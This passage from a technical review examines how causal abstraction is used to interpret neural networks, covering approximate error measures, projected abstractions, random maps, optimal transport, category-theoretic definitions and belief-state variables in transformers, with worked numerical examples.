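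Geiger and colleagues include these choices in their 2025 definition of an approximate transformation. The researcher supplies a function that compares two high-level states, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, that reduces the results to one number. In their example, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the high-level model adds them after rounding each down to a multiple of ten. The high-level model is wrong by 10 when the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and is otherwise right, so the average error is 4.5.

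They call this graded faithfulness and argue that the right measure depends on the use. A perfectly faithful interpretation may be necessary for safety on some inputs, while an occasional error matters less on others. That flexibility is reasonable, but it makes a score meaningless unless its three ingredients are reported with it. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near one input, also produces a score of this form. LIME's distribution covers only changes to the input, so two networks that behave the same get the same score even if their internals are completely different.

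Early work on causal abstraction used the maximum over interventions, and several later methods use the average. Méloux and colleagues give a practical reason for using the average, which is that it can be approximated from samples. Samples cannot rule out a rare failure, so an experimenter who ran a million swaps on the network with values of $+5$ and $-5$ would most likely see none fail.

### Combining an approximation with an exact abstraction

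An approximate abstraction often comes from two steps. To get the ideal gas law, for example, we first approximate molecular collisions as frictionless, then abstract by replacing the molecules' average kinetic energy with temperature. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern ask how the errors from the two steps combine.

Suppose we first abstract the network exactly to $\mathcal{H}$, then approximate $\mathcal{H}$ with a simpler model $\mathcal{H}'$ that has the same variables and always stays within $\alpha$ of $\mathcal{H}$. Then $\mathcal{H}'$ is a $\tau$-$\alpha$ approximate abstraction of the network, because the translated state of the network equals the state of $\mathcal{H}$, so $\mathcal{H}'$ is equally far from both.

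The reverse order is to replace the network with an idealised version whose activations stay within $\alpha$ of the real ones, and then find an exact abstraction of the idealised version. The error is then at most $k\alpha$, where $k$ is the largest ratio of high-level difference to low-level difference between the two networks. If the sign of an activation determines the concept, the activations 0.01 and −0.01 differ by 0.02 while the concept values differ by 1, a ratio of 50, and the ratio grows without limit as the activations approach zero. The theorem assumes that every variable has finitely many values, which keeps $k$ finite. With real-valued activations, a close numerical match gives no guarantee about the concepts.

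In general, an approximate abstraction does not split into two such steps, so an exact model need not lie nearby. For example, in a chain where $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and $X_2$ causes $X_3$, merging $X_1$ and $X_3$ into one high-level variable means that this variable has to be both a cause and an effect of $X_2$. No acyclic high-level model can do that, so changing the high-level mechanisms will never make the abstraction exact. A second example, with a different kind of merger, rules out repairing the low-level model instead.

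A low-level repair always exists for constructive abstractions. For the noisy network, the repair is a network that ignores $n$. But the theorem guarantees only a model with the same variables and suitable new mechanisms, and that model may behave very differently from the original. The existence of a repair is therefore not evidence that a network nearly implements the algorithm.

### Comparing the models in four directions

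The distances so far start with an intervention on the network and compare the results in high-level terms. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that we could start or finish at either level. This gives four measures:

| Measure | Level of the intervention | Level of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | Low | High |
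| Interventional information loss | Low | Low |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | High | High |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | High | Low |

Each compares two probability distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when they are identical, and takes the largest value over a chosen set of cause and effect variables. Zennaro and colleagues go down a level by spreading a high-level value evenly over its fibre, though they concede that an even spread may be physically meaningless. For a network, it would give patterns that almost never occur the same weight as common ones, a problem that an intervention distribution solves.

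Information loss is never smaller than either consistency measure, and superresolution information loss is never larger than either. Information loss is high when the high-level value cannot recover the details of the low-level result, which is likely in a neural network, where millions of activation patterns can share one value. Superresolution information loss averages over the patterns that share a value (the fibre) before comparing, so opposite errors within a fibre can cancel. Interchange interventions come closest to interventional consistency, because the experimenter changes activations and checks a high-level prediction.

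The measures also favour different abstractions. In a simulated lung cancer model, Zennaro and colleagues chose one abstraction by minimising inconsistency and another by minimising information loss. For non-smokers, the most consistent abstraction gave a probability of a positive health index of 0.607 in the detailed model and 0.600 in the simple one. The abstraction with the least information loss gave 0.413 and 0.498. The researchers then fed the simple model's result back into the detailed model to predict car accidents among smokers. The correct probability was 0.766, and the abstraction with the least information loss gave 0.680, while the most consistent one gave 0.341.

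Another flaw of measuring only consistency is that a low error means little if the high-level model could not have failed. A model with only one possible state, for example, always has zero error. The framework behind these measures doesn't exclude such a model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes that the framework permits any surjective mapping and leaves causal agreement to be judged by the error measure. A milder form of the problem arises in interpretability when a high-level model connects inputs directly to outputs. If the network answers correctly, this model passes every test because it has no intermediate variables to swap.

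### When the input distribution changes

The average error depends on the distribution of inputs. In the noisy network with $X$ aligned to its own neuron, the average error is 0.023 when $n$ has a standard deviation of 0.5, 0.159 when it is 1, and 0.309 when it is 2, all with the same weights. The worst-case error is 1 in all three cases, so it is stable but doesn't measure how often errors occur.

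Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, propose an intermediate measure, the largest average error over all distributions close to the original. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Suppose we know only that $n$ is normal with mean zero and that its distribution is within a Wasserstein distance of 0.5 of the original. Its standard deviation is then at most 1.5, so the average error is at most 0.252.

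Their method learns a linear map $T$ from low-level to high-level states while an adversary shifts the data at both levels. They prove that the worst average squared error is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\big(r_h + \lVert Z_i\rVert + r_\ell\,\lVert T\rVert\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\lVert Z_i\rVert$ is the misfit on the original data under intervention $i$, $r_h$ and $r_\ell$ bound the shifts at the high and low levels, and $\lVert T\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the map can stretch a vector. This factor plays the same role as $k$ above, because a map that magnifies small low-level differences also magnifies any change in the inputs.

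Felekis and colleagues tested the method on two simulated models of lung cancer, one with three low-level variables and one with six. They learned each map on clean data, then measured its error on clean test data and on test data with random noise added to every sample:

| Allowance for shift during learning | Three variables, clean | Three variables, noisy | Six variables, clean | Six variables, noisy |
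|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| Radius set by theory (0.11) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| Radius of 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |

The maps learned without any allowance had the lowest errors on clean data, but those errors grew more than fivefold and almost twelvefold under noise. Small errors on one distribution therefore did not predict small errors on another. Guarantees for learned abstractions have a similar limit. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves that, under regularity conditions, a bound on the error of its learned high-level model shrinks in proportion to the training loss, but defines that error relative to a particular distribution over interventions.

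The robust method's results are more mixed than its theory suggests. The theoretical radius made the three-variable map worse on both clean and noisy data, and helped only slightly with six variables. The large improvements came from a radius of 2, about eighteen times as big. The theoretical radius is meant to cover the error from estimating a distribution with a limited sample, and doesn't measure how different future inputs will be. Researchers who want protection against new inputs have to choose how large a change to prepare for, which they can't determine from the original data.

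## Treating a concept as a distribution over activation patterns

Xia and Bareinboim change the definition of an exact abstraction instead of measuring the distance from one. In a projected abstraction, setting a concept to a value means drawing one of the low-level patterns that realise that value, with stated probabilities. The concept then has a well-defined effect even if those patterns have different effects. Overlap between the patterns for different values remains a problem, because each pattern must still map to a single value. Other researchers let the map from patterns to values be random, but this helps less than one might expect when the low-level model is a neural network.

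### Splitting a variable into a kept part and a lost part

A researcher can drop a whole variable from a causal model without disturbing the rest. Suppose an insurance company determines which plan a customer gets, and the plan determines whether a claim succeeds. To drop the plan, we let the mechanism for approval work out the plan internally. Xia and Bareinboim do the same to part of a variable:

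1. Split each low-level variable $W$ into a kept part $W^o$, which is its high-level value, and a lost part $W^u$, which records which member of the fibre occurred. A function $\delta$ puts them back together, so that $W = \delta(W^o, W^u)$.
2. Move the lost part into the noise terms, which are the random inputs that the model does not explain.
3. Give the lost part a distribution that depends on the high-level value and on the variable's direct causes.
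4. Build each high-level mechanism from the low-level one. Reconstruct the low-level inputs with $\delta$, run the low-level mechanism, and translate the result with $\tau$.

Step 3 determines what a high-level intervention means. If a researcher sets the concept to $x$ while its direct causes have the values $\mathrm{pa}$, the low-level variable takes the value $w$ with probability

$$P(\sigma = w) = P\big(w \mid \tau(w) = x,\ \mathrm{pa}\big).$$

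This distribution over the fibre is the soft low-level intervention $\sigma$ that implements the hard high-level intervention. If the concept shares unobserved causes with other variables, the formula also conditions on what those causes imply for the other variables.

These steps are the paper's Algorithm 1. According to Theorem 1, the resulting high-level model agrees with the low-level model on every observational, interventional and counterfactual probability that the high-level variables can express. The theorem does not require the abstract invariance condition, but the agreement holds only if we interpret each high-level intervention as its soft counterpart. A single low-level intervention can still have a very different effect from the one the high-level model predicts.

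Algorithm 1 requires all the mechanisms of the low-level model, the distribution of its noise, and a deterministic $\tau$ that gives each concept its own group of variables. The theory also assumes that the variables have finitely many values and no causal loops. For a neural network, the mechanisms are available, but the distribution of inputs is usually known only through samples. Step 3 needs the probability of each activation pattern given a concept value and a context, and this distribution is hard to estimate with thousands of activations per layer.

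### The effect of a cheap plan

In the full version of the insurance example, the two companies have the same number of customers and sell the same three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. Plan 3 is expensive and has an approval probability of 0.9. Half of each company's customers have plan 3. Of the rest, company 1 puts four in five on plan 1, while company 2 puts four in five on plan 2.

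A data scientist who records only "cheap" or "expensive" wants to know how a cheap plan affects approval. The projected definition uses each company's own proportions:

$$\text{company 1: } 0.8(0.9) + 0.2(0.1) = 0.74, \qquad \text{company 2: } 0.2(0.9) + 0.8(0.1) = 0.26.$$

Xia and Bareinboim consider several other readings of "set the plan to cheap". Applied to this example, with the two plans' decisions treated as independent, they give very different answers:

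| Reading of "cheap plan" | Approval at company 1 | Approval at company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always plan 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always plan 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Approve only if both cheap plans would | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Approve if either cheap plan would | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Draw a plan in the overall proportions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Draw a plan in the company's proportions | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The first four options are arbitrary or extreme. Using the overall proportions ignores the company, even though a cheap plan from company 1 is usually the good one. Another option is to check which plan the customer would have had without the intervention. This fails for anyone who would have had the expensive plan, and it makes approval depend on the unobserved factors that led to the original plan.

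The choice of proportions is sensible, but Xia and Bareinboim accept that some uses may call for a different one. For example, if a regulator forced company 2 to put all its cheap customers on plan 1, 0.26 would be a poor forecast.

The paper gives 0.596 for the effect over all customers, weighting company 1 by 0.7 and company 2 by 0.3. The example as stated gives each company half the customers, so the effect should be 0.50. The weights probably come from a version in the appendix where company 1 has 70 per cent of the customers. This error doesn't affect the two company-level figures.

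### The price is an extra arrow

In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan, so it makes no difference once we fix the plan. After we merge the cheap plans, approval is 0.74 at one company and 0.26 at the other even when everyone has a cheap plan. The high-level graph therefore needs a direct arrow from company to approval, which the detailed model does not have.

Likewise, whenever a merged variable hides differences that affect later variables, its causes gain arrows to its effects. If it has two effects, they also stay correlated after the researcher fixes the merged variable. For example, if the plan also determined how long a claim takes, approval and waiting time would both still depend on which cheap plan the customer had. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a graph built with these additions and a further rule for unobserved common causes contains all the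 necessary connections and no others.

They tested the extra arrow with coloured images of handwritten digits. Odd digits were red 90 per cent of the time, and even digits were blue 90 per cent of the time. Blue images were light with probability 0.7, and red images were light with probability 0.3. A label gave the colour correctly 90 per cent of the time. The high-level model kept only whether an image was light or dark. The task was to estimate how often the label would be "red" if the image had to be light and the digit was 0.

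These figures give an answer of about 0.14 for any even digit and 0.74 for any odd one. A graph without an arrow from digit to label allows only one answer for both, so a model restricted to that graph never learned the right value. A model with the arrow improved steadily with more data. The model with the arrow also had a lower error than a model trained on the full images, which had to learn much more detail.

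The extra arrow makes the high-level model much less useful for interpretability. Such a model is informative largely because of the arrows it leaves out. For example, the algorithm for hierarchical equality implies that the four objects affect the answer only through the two comparisons. If the activations for "c equals d" also carry details of c and d that change the answer, the projected model has arrows from the objects straight to the output. The model is then accurate but no longer supports the claim that the network works by comparing the results of two comparisons.

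At the extreme, this makes the existence of a projected abstraction uninformative. Suppose we merge all three insurance plans into a single value, "some plan". Theorem 1 still applies, and the high-level model correctly gives approval rates of 0.82 at company 1 and 0.58 at company 2. But the plan variable contributes nothing, because the company's entire effect on approval passes through the extra arrow. A researcher who proposes a projected abstraction of a network should therefore report how much of the effect passes through the concept and how much depends on the context once the concept is fixed.

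### What the projected definition implies for interchange interventions

Xia and Bareinboim leave applications to mechanistic interpretability for future work. The following is an inference from their definition that they did not test on a network.

An interchange intervention inserts a pattern that arose in the source's context, whereas an intervention under the projected definition inserts one that would be typical in the base's context. If all patterns with the same value have the same effects, the two interventions do too, but otherwise their effects can differ.

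Suppose a network processes insurance claims and some group of its activations encodes the plan. The experimenter takes a customer of company 2 as the base and sets the plan to "cheap" by copying activations from a randomly chosen customer with a cheap plan. Half of those customers have plan 1, so the claim succeeds with probability 0.50, whereas the projected definition gives 0.26. For a base from company 1, the swap again gives 0.50, but the projected definition gives 0.74. Both methods average 0.50 across the two companies, so the disagreement shows only if the experimenter reports results for each company separately.

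The conjunction network shows the same problem in a case small enough to check completely. Consider the faulty alignment of p with $h_1$, and a base where p is False and q is True. Setting p to True works with the activation 0.94, taken from a source where q is False, but fails with 0.60, taken from a source where q is True. If we treat q as the context, the projected definition supplies 0.60, because q is True in the base. Ordinary swaps succeed for fifteen of the sixteen base–source pairs. If we replace every source with one that has the same p but the base's q, only fourteen succeed. The additional failure is the swap that used 0.94, which had worked because its source had a different q from the base.

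Both procedures are valid, but they answer different questions. Exact realisation requires patterns that share a value to have the same effects whatever context they come from, and mismatched sources are a good test of this. The projected definition concerns what normally happens when the concept takes a given value in a given situation. An experimenter can estimate this by drawing only sources that share the base's context, such as customers of the same company. If matched and mismatched sources give clearly different results, patterns that share a value differ in their effects, and the difference is related to the context.

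However, matching fails if the context includes the whole input. A network computes its activations deterministically from the input, so every matching source then has the same concept value as the base, and there is nothing to swap. The formula for $\sigma$ fails in the same case because it conditions on an event with probability zero. Researchers therefore have to choose which features of the input count as context, and their choice can change the effect.

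They might instead use the base's original pattern to choose a source. Xia and Bareinboim object to this partly because the original value is usually unobservable after an intervention. Anyone can record that value in a neural network, but it doesn't determine which pattern should replace it when the base and source have different concept values, which is the only case where the intervention changes the concept.

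When no matching source exists, a generative model could supply the activation pattern. Xia and Bareinboim used one to draw images from the soft intervention, and it produced convincing coloured digits even when the kept part was a single bit. Their previous method tried to reconstruct the image from the kept part alone. It used a sixteen-dimensional representation and failed with one bit. However, a convincing image does not prove that the intervention was correct, and activations are harder to judge by eye than digits.

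### Letting the map itself be random

A projected abstraction still requires $\tau$ to be a function, so it can't represent overlap. In the noisy network, where $h = X + n$ and the output is the sign of $h$, a Markov kernel can, by giving each activation a probability for each concept value:

$$\kappa(+1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2h}}.$$

At $h = 0.5$, this is 0.73.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) takes such maps as the general case. Causal spaces are an alternative to structural causal models that starts from probability theory. A transformation between two causal spaces consists of a kernel between their states and a map between their variables. It must preserve the ordinary distribution and the effects of interventions. Deterministic maps are the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1, and the paper rejects them as "not sufficiently expressive".

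A kernel removes the need to force each pattern into one value, but it does not make the noisy network an exact implementation of a model where $X$ determines the output. Suppose we set $h$ to 0.5. The network certainly outputs $+1$. If we translate first, $X$ is $+1$ with probability 0.73 and $-1$ with probability 0.27, and the high-level model then produces an output from $X$. Write $a$ and $b$ for the probabilities that it outputs $+1$ when $X$ is $+1$ and $-1$ respectively. For the two routes to agree,

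$$0.73\,a + 0.27\,b = 1.$$

A weighted average of two probabilities can equal 1 only if both are 1, so the high-level model must output $+1$ whatever $X$ is. Setting $h$ to $-0.5$ implies that it must always output $-1$, so no high-level mechanism satisfies both requirements.

The argument applies to any deterministic network whose output we read without error. If a kernel links one pattern to several concept values, the abstraction can be exact only if those values all have the same effect on the output in every context where we insert the pattern. Kernels are still useful for describing overlap and for measuring an approximate abstraction, but they do not make an abstraction exact when the overlapping values have different effects.

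Intervening with a distribution instead of a single pattern lets a high-level model match the network's output, but not the value of the concept. If we draw $h$ from the activations that occur when $X$ is $+1$, the network outputs $+1$ in 84.1 per cent of runs. A high-level model that copies $X$ to the output with that reliability predicts this result correctly. However, if we use $\kappa$ to translate the drawn activations back, they count as $X = +1$ only about 78 per cent of the time, although we had set $X$ to $+1$ with certainty.

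### Maps learned by optimal transport

Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues (2023) proposed COTA, a method that learns a random map from data, in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions*. Optimal transport studies how to turn one probability distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost. A transport plan records how much probability moves from each starting point to each destination, and it may split the probability at one point among several destinations.

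COTA needs the causal graphs of both models, a finite set of interventions, the map $\omega$ that pairs low-level interventions with high-level ones, and samples from both models with and without the interventions. It does not need the models' mechanisms. For each pair of interventions, it computes a plan that carries the low-level samples to the high-level samples. It solves for all the plans together, with constraints from the rules of causal inference that relate the distributions of one model under different interventions. The transport cost also depends on $\omega$. COTA then combines the plans into a single map, which gives each low-level sample a probability distribution over high-level samples.

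The map is therefore random, but its probabilities need not describe overlap between concept values. Suppose a low-level model has three equally common patterns and a high-level model has two equally common values. Each pattern has a probability of one third and each value has a probability of one half, so any transport plan has to split at least one pattern. This happens even if every pattern clearly belongs to one value and the frequencies differ only because of sampling error. To make the computation easier, COTA also includes a penalty that favours spread-out plans. Felekis and colleagues present the probabilities as uncertainty about the learned abstraction. A probability of 0.5 in the map is not evidence that the same pattern occurs half the time with each concept value.

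*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* uses kernels for a different purpose. Its problem is how to carry causal conclusions from one population to another, for instance from a trial of a respiratory therapy in city hospitals to a rural region. The two models have the same variables, the same graph and the same interventions, but some mechanisms differ. A kernel $K$ is consistent if it turns the source population's distribution into the target's under every intervention $i$:

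$$K_{\#}\,P^{\,i}_{\text{source}} = P^{\,i}_{\text{target}}.$$

$K_{\#}$ passes a whole distribution through the kernel $K$. With finitely many states, $K$ is a table of probabilities and each intervention adds linear equations for its entries, so a computer can check whether an exact map exists. If none does, the error of the best approximate map gives an interval for the causal effect in the target population, valid for all targets within a stated range. In tests on synthetic data and one ecological dataset, the intervals contained the true value.

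This map may be random, but it does not merge multiple low-level patterns into one concept, because both models have the same level of detail. The work shows how to reason with an imperfect kernel, but applying it to a network and a much smaller high-level model would take further theory.

### Category-theoretic accounts

Category theory suits causal abstraction because it describes processes by how they combine, and abstraction mainly requires that two ways of combining them give the same result. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, define an abstraction as a natural transformation, a family of translations with one for each high-level variable. Translating a mechanism's inputs and running the high-level version must always match running the low-level version and translating its output. The mechanisms may be Markov kernels, but the translations must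 be deterministic, so the definition covers random systems but excludes cases where the same activation pattern can realise two values of a concept.

They also give a second definition that reverses the direction. A kernel maps each high-level value to a distribution over the low-level values that realise it, using their probabilities in the low-level model. This map is random, but a deterministic map must be able to recover the high-level value from its output, so the fibres cannot overlap, unlike in the noisy network.

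Instead of merging low-level values that have the same effects, the reversed definition merges values whose relative frequencies don't depend on their causes. Write $w$ for a low-level value, $x$ for its high-level value and $c$ for the high-level value of its causes. The requirement is

$$P(w \mid c) = P(w \mid x)\,P(x \mid c).$$

The causes may influence which high-level value occurs, but not which low-level value realises it. Englberger and Dhami give the example of a campaign that affects all voters equally. If the campaign changes only how many people vote yes, and not which people do so given that total, then the total captures the campaign's whole effect.

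This condition explains when a projected abstraction needs its extra arrow. For a chain in which a cause affects a concept and the concept affects an outcome, Englberger and Dhami show that the merged variables generally still form a chain only if all members of a fibre have the same effect on the outcome or the cause does not influence which member occurs. Neither holds in the insurance example. If both companies put four in five of their cheap customers on plan 1, a cheap plan would lead to approval with probability 0.74 at either company. The abstract invariance condition would still fail, but the graph would need no arrow from company to approval. The corresponding case in a network is a fibre whose internal variation is unrelated to the context. Matched and unmatched sources would then insert patterns with the same probabilities.

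Lorenz and Tull give a broader account that also separates questions about a model from its individual mechanisms. They point out that Englberger and Dhami's main definition, after a correction, is stricter than ordinary constructive abstraction because it requires agreement for each mechanism. Their own general condition is that $\tau$ be "epic", a counterpart of surjectivity, which means that two different high-level processes always remain distinguishable when $\tau$ supplies their inputs. This condition alone allows a random $\tau$. For example, a map that reports a two-valued concept correctly 90 per cent of the time is epic, since the errors reduce the difference between two processes without eliminating it. But their exact transformations still require a deterministic $\tau$, and for a deterministic network the argument about weighted averages limits what a random $\tau$ could add.

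### What researchers have tried on neural networks

Most of this work has not been applied to the internals of trained networks. COTA and the work on transportability relate explicit causal models to one another. The categorical papers discuss interpretability only in theory. For example, Englberger and Dhami describe sparse autoencoders as a search for a deterministic abstraction. These autoencoders rewrite activations as combinations of many learned features. Xia and Bareinboim train neural networks to estimate causal effects from images, but they do not examine how those networks compute their answers.

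*PLOT* is the exception, as it applies optimal transport to activations. It addresses a practical problem with distributed alignment search (DAS), which must train and test a separate rotation at each site where a concept might be. PLOT first swaps activations at many candidate sites and records how each swap changes the network's output. It does the same for each variable in the high-level model. Optimal transport then matches variables to sites whose swaps have similar effects. To intervene on a concept, PLOT moves the activations at the sites with the largest weights towards their source values, in proportion to each site's weight.

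The method worked on a small network for hierarchical equality and a recurrent network for binary addition. It also worked on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. On Gemma, its best interventions without a learned rotation came within 3.5 percentage points of full DAS. Using PLOT to choose where to run DAS gave similar accuracy to the full search and took about a twentieth of the time.

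A fractional weight in PLOT, unlike a probability in a kernel, describes how strongly the method associates a concept with a site. A weight of 0.3 doesn't mean that an activation pattern at that site has a 30% chance of standing for True, and PLOT never assigns patterns to concept values. Each intervention is also deterministic once the experimenter has chosen the base and source. PLOT's results show that optimal transport can find useful places to intervene in a language model, but they don't test whether the model's concepts are probabilistically realised there.

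## Redefining the concept so that the mapping becomes exact

When activations match a concept only 84 per cent of the time, the researcher may have chosen a concept that doesn't fit the network. The network computes something definite, and using that as the high-level variable might have given an exact abstraction. This approach therefore replaces the concept and keeps the exact definition of abstraction, whereas a projected abstraction keeps the concept and changes what it means to set its value.

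### Splitting and merging values

If the members of a fibre have different effects, we can split the fibre into groups with uniform effects, then merge any groups whose effects are the same. The conjunction network is small enough to do this by hand. Its first neuron, $h_1$, takes four values on real inputs, and the effect of each depends on the second neuron, $h_2$:

| Value of $h_1$ | Input that produces it | Values of $h_2$ for which the network answers True |
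|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | p True, q False | 0.94 and 1.28 |
| 0.60 | p True, q True | 1.28 |
| 0 | p False, q False | None |
| −0.34 | p False, q True | None |

The fibre for "p is True" splits in two and the fibre for "p is False" stays whole, which gives three groups, numbered 2, 1 and 0 from the top. The second neuron also has three groups, with 1.28 at level 2, 0.94 at level 1 and the other values at level 0. The network answers True exactly when the two levels add up to at least 3, so a high-level model that uses this rule passes every interchange intervention.

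However, the model's variables are no longer p and q. Level 2 of the first variable means "p and not q", a concept nobody set out to find. Rotating the activations, as distributed alignment search does, also gives an exact model but keeps both original concepts. A researcher who splits values too early can miss a simpler description in another basis.

Krzysztof Chalupka, Frederick Eberhardt and Pietro Perona developed a version of this idea for images, called causal feature learning. It groups images that give a target behaviour the same probability when an experimenter presents them. This requirement is weaker than the abstract invariance condition, which requires the same high-level result in every context. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference*, note that researchers can verify the weaker condition from data, but that this condition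 supports weaker conclusions.

In hierarchical equality, the answer is True when both pairs match or both differ. The variable $Y_2$ is True when the second pair matches. Suppose the first pair matches half the time. Setting $Y_2$ to either value then makes the answer True with probability 0.5, so a rule that compared only these probabilities would merge the two values and erase the variable. Comparing effects context by context keeps the values separate, because changing $Y_2$ flips the answer whether or not the first pair matches.

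### Learning which differences don't matter

Nobody can list the effects of every pattern in a large network. If we know nothing about the mechanisms, the only grouping certain to satisfy the invariance condition is the one that gives every pattern its own value. The resulting high-level model is exact, but it doesn't simplify anything.

Kroeger and colleagues get coarser groups from known invariances. A structural invariance is a transformation $g$ of a group's activations that makes no difference to any variable that directly depends on them:

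$$f_V(c,z,u) = f_V\big(g(c),z,u\big).$$

Here $f_V$ is the mechanism of such a variable, $c$ is the group's pattern, $z$ gives the variable's other direct causes and $u$ is the context. The equality must hold for all of them. If we connect every pattern to its transformed versions, each connected set becomes one high-level value. Kroeger and colleagues prove that these sets always satisfy the invariance condition, and that the same invariances can't guarantee that condition for any coarser grouping.

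In the noisy network, one neuron holds the concept $X$, another holds the noise $n$, and the output is the sign of their sum $h$. Adding any number to the first neuron and subtracting it from the second leaves $h$ unchanged. This invariance groups patterns by their sum. If the output is the next variable in the model, multiplying both neurons by the same positive number is also an invariance, and the groups reduce to "positive sum" and "negative sum", apart from a sum of exactly zero. In both cases, a group can contain patterns with different values of $X$. For example, $(+1, -1.5)$ and $(-1, +0.5)$ both sum to −0.5, so they have the same new value.

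Kroeger and colleagues learn such groups with contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar representations to transformed versions of the same example. In a simulated election, the encoder had to compress three district votes into two numbers, and the order of the votes didn't matter. The method estimated the effect of fixing one province's votes more accurately than an earlier method that tried to preserve all the information. It also estimated the effect of a pneumonia treatment on a dataset of about 6,000 chest X-rays, with lower errors than the earlier method at every representation size.

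For the X-rays, Kroeger and colleagues assumed that shifting, cropping, flipping or blurring an image changes nothing relevant. This is a strong assumption because blurring could remove signs of disease. In a neural network, an experimenter can test a proposed invariance by transforming the activations and running the later layers, but only on a sample of patterns and contexts.

Another way to redefine variables is to change their coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider models where each concept has its own block of coordinates. They prove that every constructive abstraction on those blocks survives an invertible map within each block followed by a reordering of coordinates, provided each block is redefined to follow its coordinates. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction. For example, suppose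 we replace the first of two binary variables with one that records whether the two differ. Setting the original first variable to 0 then becomes copying the second variable into the new first one, which is not a hard intervention.

The theorem assumes an exact abstraction, so it doesn't provide a way to find one, but it does suggest looking at maps that mix blocks. An invertible map within a block only renames the block's patterns, so it can't remove overlap or make a fibre's effects uniform. The rotation in the conjunction network helped because it mixed two blocks of one neuron each.

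### Replacing the concept by what the network computes

Splitting and merging turned $X$ into a new variable $S$, the sign of $h$ in the noisy network. An interchange intervention that inserts the source's $h$ also inserts the source's $S$, and the network outputs that value. IIA rises from 0.841 to 1 without any change to the network or the swapped activations.

The 15.9 per cent of cases that used to count as failures are now the cases in which $S$ differs from $X$. In this network the new model is also nearly trivial, because $S$ is just the output renamed. A researcher can always obtain an exact abstraction by aligning a variable with the last step of the computation.

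The redefinition is more informative in the network that compares two noisy concepts. Neither sign alone determines the answer, so a model that compares the two signs makes a nontrivial prediction about the output when one sign comes from another input. This prediction is correct for every swap, whereas IIA with the original concepts was 0.733. The encoding errors are now measured separately, by the 84.1 per cent agreement between each sign and its concept.

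Only that agreement depends on the inputs, while the comparison of signs stays perfect. The following figures are for the same weights with different amounts of noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | IIA with the original concepts | IIA with the signs | Agreement of each sign with its concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.956 | 1 | 0.977 |
| 1 | 0.733 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.573 | 1 | 0.691 |

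The third column shows that the network uses the same algorithm at every noise level. A researcher who reported only the second column might conclude that it uses a different one on noisier inputs.

### Treating the network's belief as the variable

Replacing $h$ with its sign discards information. An activation of 2 is much better evidence that $X$ is $+1$ than an activation of 0.1, but both have the same sign. With noise of standard deviation 1, the sign carries about 0.37 bits of information about $X$, and $h$ carries about 0.49. The high-level variable could instead be $b$, the probability that $X$ is $+1$ given the activation, which is $\kappa(+1\mid h)$ in the discussion of random maps.

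Each activation has exactly one value of $b$, so the overlap disappears. The network outputs $+1$ whenever $b$ exceeds one half, so the abstraction is exact. But $b$ is a relabelling of $h$, and any other one-to-one relabelling would be just as exact. We can call $b$ a belief because it matches the real frequencies, and whether it matches them depends on the inputs. At $h = 0.5$, for example, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.56 if the standard deviation of the noise rises from 1 to 2.

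The case for belief variables is strongest when a network's input doesn't determine the concept's value. A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. Several states can emit the same symbol, so the sequence of symbols doesn't reveal the current state, but it does determine the ideal belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a transformer on a process with three hidden states. They found a plane in the residual stream (the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer) where the activations formed almost the same fractal pattern as the ideal beliefs.

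In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) ran later experiments with stricter controls, training 15 small transformers on processes with four hidden states at three levels of difficulty. All 15 predicted the next symbol almost as well as an ideal observer. A linear regression on their activations explained 93 per cent of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs in the easy condition and 78 per cent in the hard one. But regression on the activations of an untrained transformer was about as accurate, and regression on just the last four symbols was at least as accurate. Recovering a belief from the activations is therefore poor evidence that the network learned to compute it.

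The same paper tested whether a few discrete states could replace the belief. Abdullah X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each to a hidden state, and swapped activations between inputs from the same cluster or from different ones. The change in output is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
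| Ideal observer's best guess of the state is right | 55.7% | 51.7% | 38.0% |
| Cluster matches the true state | 49.1% | 43.2% | 29.1% |
| Change in output, same cluster | 0.0087 | 0.0073 | 0.0010 |
| Change in output, different cluster | 0.2356 | 0.0795 | 0.0030 |

In the easy condition, even an ideal observer identifies the hidden state little more than half the time, so no network could realise it exactly. The clusters still work fairly well as high-level values there, since a swap between clusters changes the output 27 times as much as a swap within one. In the hard condition, the ratio is only 3, and setting the activation to the correct cluster's average did not bring the output detectably closer to its target than using a wrong cluster's average did. Abdullah X suggests that the network's representation in the hard condition is smooth, without four distinct regions. If so, the belief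 would be a better variable than any four-valued one, but the experiment didn't intervene on beliefs directly.

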